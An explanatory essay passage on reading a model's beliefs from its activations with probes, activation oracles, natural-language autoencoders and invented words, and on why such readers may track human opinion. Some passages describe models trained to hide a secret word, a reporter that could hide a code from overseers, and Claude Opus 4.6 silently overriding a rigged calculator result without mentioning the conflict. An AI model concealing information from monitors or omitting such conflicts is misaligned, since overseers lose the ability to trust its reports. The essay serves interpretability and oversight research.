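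The false conjectures would be especially useful for testing probes. People usually propose a conjecture because they think it is true. If it turns out to be false, the correct answer differs from the one people would have guessed, and a probe can't match both. Adamczewski mentions two prominent examples from 2026, the unit distance conjecture in geometry and the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, both of which AI systems helped to disprove.

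The year's most famous result, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, would be a worse test. Mathematicians had assumed for decades that the hypothesis was true, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, so a probe that answered "true" might only have detected their opinion. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the hypothesis, a statement about how prime numbers are distributed, in November with the help of Claude. The proof takes up 17 million lines of Lean, and the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified it within about a day, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). No person could check an argument of that length, but a small program can verify every step, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on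 machines to check new results* explains, so we can be sure of a label without being able to follow the reasoning behind it.

Nobody appears to have published a study that probes a model's activations on statements like these. In the closest work, *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open conjectures in geometry and estimate how likely it was to settle each one. On the 87 that were clearly stated and still open, its estimates averaged 62%, but it settled only nine (10%). It still tended to give higher estimates to the conjectures it later settled, with an AUROC of 0.714, though with so few successes that figure has a sampling error of about 0.1. The study also tested what the model says about its abilities, not whether its activations contain information about a conjecture's truth.

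Researchers outside the companies would have to run a proper test on open models, because they can't read the activations of the models that settled most of these conjectures. The open models must also not have seen the answers. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a set of 68 conjectures with no known proof as of August 2026, warns that a published solution may enter the training data of later models. With only 147 labels, chance alone could move a useless probe's AUROC from 0.5 to nearly 0.6, even if half the labels were "true" and half "false".

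The labels also need to be certain. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) uses a fairer sample, drawing conjectures at random from research papers, but its reviewers must judge the proofs and may return the verdict "inconclusive". Their verdicts are less certain labels than Lean's acceptance of a proof.

Even a successful test would address only part of the objection. Statements about integer sequences use concepts that people and models share, so testing on them could show whether a truth direction extends to answers no one knew, but not what happens when a model thinks about the subject in concepts people lack. Most of these conjectures have also probably received little attention, so a person could perhaps have settled some of them in a month.

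### One pass or three days of work

The biggest obstacle is that the models reach these answers through long trial and error. Adamczewski gave each model a computer with Lean, Python and an algebra system, and up to 72 hours of working time. The model writes out ideas, tests them, reads the error messages and tries again. A probe on a contrast pair reads activations from a single pass, in which the model processes the conjecture and the word "Yes" once, through a fixed number of layers. Those activations are very unlikely to already contain an answer that may have taken the model three days to work out.

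If the probe failed, it would most likely be because the model had not yet computed the answer. The failure would not show whether the model would have stored the answer along one direction. The methods that Canavan and colleagues compared also had to judge each statement without written reasoning, but a single forward pass can complete much more of the reasoning needed for school maths.

How much a network can compute in a single pass depends partly on its number of layers. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) describes networks trained on artificial logic puzzles. A linear probe could identify which intermediate statements were provable, and was more accurate in networks with more layers. But this held for proofs up to six steps deep, the maximum depth in their training, and a research proof can require thousands of steps.

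The alternative is to probe the model while it reasons. In *Deep Hidden Cognition Facilitates Reliable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025), the best probes on individual attention heads reached up to 85% accuracy at judging whether a step in a written solution was correct. These were school maths problems, and picking the best of many heads tends to inflate the accuracy, but the result shows that one can run a probe along a chain of reasoning.

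Where to probe in the chain of thought is less obvious. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes copying activations from a model's written reasoning into a run where the same model had to answer immediately. On average, only 17% of the copied activations led to the right answer in Llama 3.1 8B, and 28% in Qwen 2.5 7B. The others may have contained useful information that the model couldn't use in the second run, but a probe that reads one arbitrary point in the reasoning could easily miss the answer.

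Waiting until the end creates a different problem. By then the model has usually written down its conclusion, and the probe may just be detecting that conclusion in the text, where a person could read it without a probe. The test is informative only if the text is misleading, for example when the model has proved a conjecture false but writes that it is true.

Researchers could create that situation deliberately with a quirky model. They could train an open model to work on each problem and then report the machine-checked verdict to Alice and the answer mathematicians expected to Bob. They could then fit a probe to Alice's easier theorems and test it on conjectures that the model had settled while answering Bob. They would have to keep those verdicts out of the training data, or the model could memorise them instead of working them out. They would also need a model that settles enough conjectures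 by itself, because the formula for the share recovered becomes meaningless when the floor and the ceiling are close together. That already happened on two of the original 12 datasets, with questions as simple as who wrote a book.

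## What could recover an answer that a single direction misses?

If a linear probe failed on answers that a model had demonstrably computed, researchers would need another way to read them. The remedies below all assume that the model has computed the answer. If it hasn't, only a prompt or a change in training that leads it to compute the answer could help.

### Probes that take the context into account

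A nonlinear probe can undo a sign flip. In the earlier example of steel and concrete bridges with opposite signs, each activation held two numbers, c for the material and p for the product of material and answer. No weighted sum of c and p gives the answer, but this formula does:

|c + p| − |c − p|

With the values in the earlier table, the result is 1 for every true "Yes" text and −1 for every false one. A neural network needs only four hidden neurons to calculate it. The probe can't work from the difference between the two texts, because subtracting one from the other removes the information about the material. It also needs labels for both materials, however flexible it is.

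Sometimes nobody knows which contexts a model treats differently. Michael, Botha and Tenney (2020), in *Asking without Telling*, built a probe that can discover them. It trains on yes-or-no labels, but sorts the "Yes" cases into classes of its own, each with its own direction wᵢ:

P(Yes) = σ(log Σ exp(wᵢ · x)),

where σ is the sigmoid function. A high value for one class is enough for a "Yes". Michael and colleagues used it to study grammar and names, not truth. They trained it only to tell names and similar expressions from other noun phrases. On the language model ELMo, it grouped people together as a class, while on BERT it put people with places and nationalities. For the bridges, two classes would be enough. With weights of (5, 10) and (−5, −10) on c and p, and a constant of −5 in each class, the probe gives true "Yes" texts a probability of 0.99 and false ones 0.01. One class picks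 out the steel bridges that will stand and the other the concrete ones, so the probe would also reveal the hidden context.

The main objection to flexible probes is that they may work out the answer themselves. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed checking for this with a control task, in which each word gets an arbitrary label that stays the same wherever the word appears. Researchers could similarly toss a coin for each bridge, train the probe to predict the results, and test it on new sentences about the same bridges. The labels follow no rule, so the probe can succeed only by memorising them. Suppose one probe gets 90% on the real task and 85% on the control task, while a smaller probe gets 86% and 55%. The smaller probe's score is better evidence about the activations. Following Hewitt and Liang's advice, Michael and colleagues chose the smallest hidden layer that reached at least 97%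 of the best score.

A control task can detect a probe that memorises its labels, but not one that calculates the answer itself. A probe that counts the people in a molecule-by-molecule simulation would pass, because it would do badly on random labels. Researchers can get better evidence by comparing the probe with one on an untrained network, or by changing the activations to see whether the output changes, as they did with Othello-GPT. Neither check shows that the probe will use the right sign in a context where nobody has labels.

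Some ways of storing answers would defeat any small probe. In 2022, the Alignment Research Center held a contest for ways to get honest answers out of the predictor in the vault example. Its *ELK prize results* describes a predictor that keeps a list of claims in an internal language. Where it stores a given fact might depend on which other facts it detected first. A probe that reads one fixed place would then miss the fact, and finding it would require searching the list.

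### Using "and" to connect contexts

CCS can't choose the signs for steel and concrete because no contrast pair contains both, but a sentence with "and" can contain both. If a is "This steel bridge will stand" and b is "This concrete bridge will stand", a third claim is "Both bridges will stand". If a probe can read the model's answer to each claim, but any of the three readings may be reversed, there are eight possible combinations of reversed and unreversed readings. For each, the table shows how many of the four true/false combinations of a and b make the third reading the conjunction of the first two.

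| Reversed readings | Combinations that fit, out of 4 |
|---|---|
| None | 4 |
| a | 2 |
| b | 2 |
| a and b | 2 |
| The conjunction | 0 |
| a and the conjunction | 2 |
| b and the conjunction | 2 |
| All three | 2 |

Only the correct signs always fit. "Not" can't identify them because it treats true and false symmetrically, so a probe that reverses every answer still passes a test based on it. "And" breaks this symmetry because it is true in only one of the four combinations. The test needs no labels, and it extends Burns and colleagues' check with "and" from one context to several. If the four combinations are equally common and the readings are accurate, the chance that any wrong choice of signs still fits after ten pairs of bridges is at most 0.6%.

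The bridges need to include some that fall, because if every bridge stands, four of the eight choices fit perfectly. Safety data are often lopsided in this way, like the computer commands, which were nearly all harmless.

The test also assumes that the model evaluates the conjunction as it reads it and stores the result where a probe can find it. This seems reasonable for simple facts, since probes on an 8-billion-parameter Llama were nearly perfect on pairs of city facts joined by "and". It is much less clear whether a model would combine two difficult predictions about bridges in a single pass. The test could still work if the conjunction had a different sign for each pair of materials, because researchers could test each pair separately. But it fails if the sign depends on something they haven't thought to separate.

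A commenter on Burns's post proposed a related test using implication. If a probe marks "P" and "if P then Q" as true, it should also mark "Q" as true. This rule alone is weaker than the test with "and", because four of the eight choices of signs never break it. For example, if the readings of "P" and of the implication are both reversed, the probe never marks both true, so the rule never applies. The commenter also suggested adding "and", "or" and other rules of logic, which would remove this weakness.

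The commenter mainly wanted to distinguish a superhuman model's beliefs from what people would say, assuming that a more intelligent thinker is more consistent. Testing for consistency might also expose beliefs that the model merely attributes to someone else or to an imaginary world, since it would have less reason to make those consistent.

The strongest objection is that logic allows far too many answers. Anyone can label 100 unrelated claims true or false at random, then use logic to work out the label of every compound claim. All 2¹⁰⁰ ways of doing this are consistent. The example with bridges works only because each reading already matches the model's answer or its opposite. If the probe has found human opinion instead, "and" will fix the signs of human opinion. As Farquhar and colleagues warned, other people's beliefs can be about as consistent as the model's own. The Alignment Research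 Center adds that some facts have little connection to the rest, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. It can also be hard to tell whether someone has tampered with a camera from everything else people can observe.

### Raising an alarm if any consistent view objects

Another proposal under Burns's post avoids having to identify the model's own view. Researchers first collect inputs that are clearly good, such as plans that obviously leave the diamond in the vault. For a new input x, they search for the most consistent predictor f that puts x on the opposite side from the good ones:

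badness(x) = the highest consistency of any f for which f(x) ≠ f(clearly good inputs).

The proposal raises an alarm about a plan if even one very consistent predictor does not group it with the good plans. Suppose a thief's plan would leave a convincing fake in front of the camera. A predictor that tracks what people would believe groups this plan with the good ones, but a predictor that tracks what the model knows does not, so the plan raises an alarm. This addresses Worry 3, that the probe finds human opinion instead of the model's answer. The proposal should catch every plan that the model knows to be bad, as long as the model represents that knowledge and the search finds it.

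The drawback is false alarms, because a safe plan that looks suspicious to people also raises an alarm, even if the model represents it as safe. If each consistent view wrongly flags 5% of good plans, and the errors are independent, then 14% of good plans raise an alarm with three views and 64% do with 20.

The sign problem makes this much worse. If all the clearly good examples are steel bridges and the new one is made of a composite, the search can reverse the sign for composites without losing consistency. Every composite bridge then raises an alarm, however safe it is. The commenter thought that false alarms might be acceptable for many uses, but only if researchers could exclude uninteresting predictors, for instance by requiring predictors to be simple or prominent. Tests with "and" could exclude predictors with reversed signs.

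### Decoders that describe activations in words

A decoder reads activations and writes text. It is usually a language model itself, so it could in principle search for an answer, use the context, and perform a complicated translation.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained copies of four language models to answer questions about the original models' activations. The copy, called an activation oracle, receives a question with some placeholder symbols in front of it. At each placeholder, the researchers take an activation v from the original model, rescale it to the length of the oracle's own activation h, and add the two:

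h′ = h + |h| · v/|v|.

The oracle then writes its answer. The oracle was trained on about a million examples of three kinds: questions about instructions in the original model's prompt, yes-or-no questions such as "Is this statement true?", and requests to predict up to 20 tokens (words or parts of words) just before or after the activations.

The researchers tested the oracles on models that had learned information which didn't appear in the text they were reading.

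| Model | What the oracle had to find | Oracle's accuracy | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | A secret word the model hints at but never says | 21% | 4% for the best earlier method using activations |
| Llama-3.3-70B | An encoded instruction the model follows but never reveals | 59% | 52% for the best earlier method using activations |
| Open models | Facts about invented people, given only their names | About 14% | About 5% for an untrained oracle |
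| Claude Haiku 3.5 | The same | 35% | – |

The oracles clearly extract something, but these scores are too low to rely on for questions whose answers nobody can check. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that an oracle often guesses wrong and that, because it wasn't trained to express uncertainty, it answers even when its confidence is low. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language Model Internals* (2026) cites a separate test on safety tasks, in which about half the free-text answers were too generic to check.

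Training an oracle on the model it is meant to read can make it worse at reading that model. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained models to hide a secret word and then trained oracles on those models' activations. In the clearest case, an oracle trained on the original model named the word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on models with other secret words and 35% for those trained on a model hiding the same word. A linear probe could still find the word inside these oracles, so they had the information but did not use it in their answers. The oracles may have learned to ignore the word because it was present throughout training but never helped to answer a question. An oracle could learn to ignore a concept that a superhuman model uses everywhere for the same reason.

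A deeper objection is that an activation oracle is a large version of the reporter in the 2021 report. It learns from questions whose answers people know, so it gets no training on whether to give the model's answer or the human one when they differ.

### Descriptions that must contain enough to rebuild the activation

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained a decoder without such questions, using two copies of the model. The first describes an activation in a few short paragraphs, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Reinforcement learning rewards the first copy when the second succeeds. The trained systems recovered 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

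This kind of decoder can sometimes reveal an answer before the model writes it. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 used a calculator that researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. Descriptions of its activations suggested that it had worked out 491 before it saw the calculator's result, and a separate analysis of its computation supported this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that such decoders may also reach information stored nonlinearly, which a linear probe could miss.

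Entrants in the 2022 contest had proposed much the same idea of rewarding a reporter if a second AI could use its answers to guess the predictor's activations. The Alignment Research Center objected that the reporter could hide a code in its wording, or in arbitrary answers to questions that people can't check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of a code in the wording, since paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French barely affected the reconstruction.

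False statements are a bigger problem. The first copy starts by learning from descriptions written by Claude, which sees the text and guesses what a model reading it might be thinking. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* repeated the training on the small model Qwen2.5-7B but asked Claude to make its descriptions false. The resulting decoder recovered 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for an ordinary one, although only 0.7% of its claims about the text were plausible. For the ordinary decoder, only 7.6% of claims were plausible, down from 21% before reinforcement learning.

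A good reconstruction doesn't show that a description is true. Most of the useful information may be in the last paragraph, which nearly always quotes the final word correctly. A decoder trained on last paragraphs alone recovered 67%. Or the false claims may vary with the text in a regular way, which the second copy learns to interpret.

The decoder for Claude Opus 4.6 is more accurate. Its claims are right 64% of the time about the theme of a text, but only 28% about a person or thing and 24% about details. "This bridge will fall" is closer to a detail than to a theme. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trust a claim more if it recurs in the descriptions of several neighbouring words, since such claims are more often true. But they could test this only on claims about the text, which anyone can check, not on claims about what the model believes.

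If a concept has no word, a decoder could try a longer description, much as one can explain a colour by listing things that have it. If no description worked, the reward for accurate reconstruction would favour an invented code, which the second copy could learn but people couldn't read. The researchers discourage such codes by starting from ordinary prose and penalising large departures from it. This keeps the descriptions readable but makes unfamiliar concepts harder to express. The 20–40% of the variance that the descriptions miss may include such concepts, or it may be unimportant detail. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that some information may be impossible to put into words. The problem is smaller for a truth probe, because "Yes" and "No" are enough to express the answer, provided the decoder can translate the model's concepts into it.

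### New words for the model's concepts

If existing words don't fit a model's concepts, people could add new ones, as Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim proposed in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025). This addresses an ontology mismatch more directly than a better probe would. It could help when a question has no definite answer in the model's terms, because people could learn those terms and ask a better question.

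Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested the method on the small model Gemma-3-4B. They added an invented word to its vocabulary and trained only that word's embedding, the list of numbers the network receives for that word. They trained it until requests such as "Give me a [new word] answer" produced answers with a chosen property, such as being short or flattering. Across seven properties, the new words closed an average of 92% of the gap between the model's usual answers and the training examples.

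The researchers then asked the model what each word meant. To check an explanation, they put it in the prompt in place of the word and measured whether the answers changed in the same way. The longer explanations closed 83% of the gap on average, but the results varied. One new word, which made the model use "like" very often, closed the whole gap, while the model's explanation of it closed only 32%. A model can therefore respond to a word correctly without being able to explain what it means.

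Some explanations worked for models but not for people. One invented word stood for single-sentence answers, and Gemma produced "lack" as a synonym. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut the average length of its replies from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median reply of a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. Few people would guess that "lack" meant "brief", so people may misread an explanation even when it uses ordinary words.

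The main objection is that someone has to supply examples of a concept before the model can learn a word for it. Most of the properties in this study were familiar ones that people had chosen. The closest to a machine concept was answers to which a stronger Gemini model assigns higher probability. Another model can measure that property, but people would struggle to define it. People would also have to learn what the word means. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves show that people can learn some machine concepts from examples, but those examples came from AlphaZero's preferences.

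For truth, the missing examples would be correct answers to superhuman questions. One of the words Hewitt and colleagues invented stood for incorrect answers, and it made Gemma's answers wrong. But Gemma explained the word as "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers", which describes bad answers in general rather than false ones. A new word for "true", learned from answers people can check, could likewise come to mean "what people would accept".
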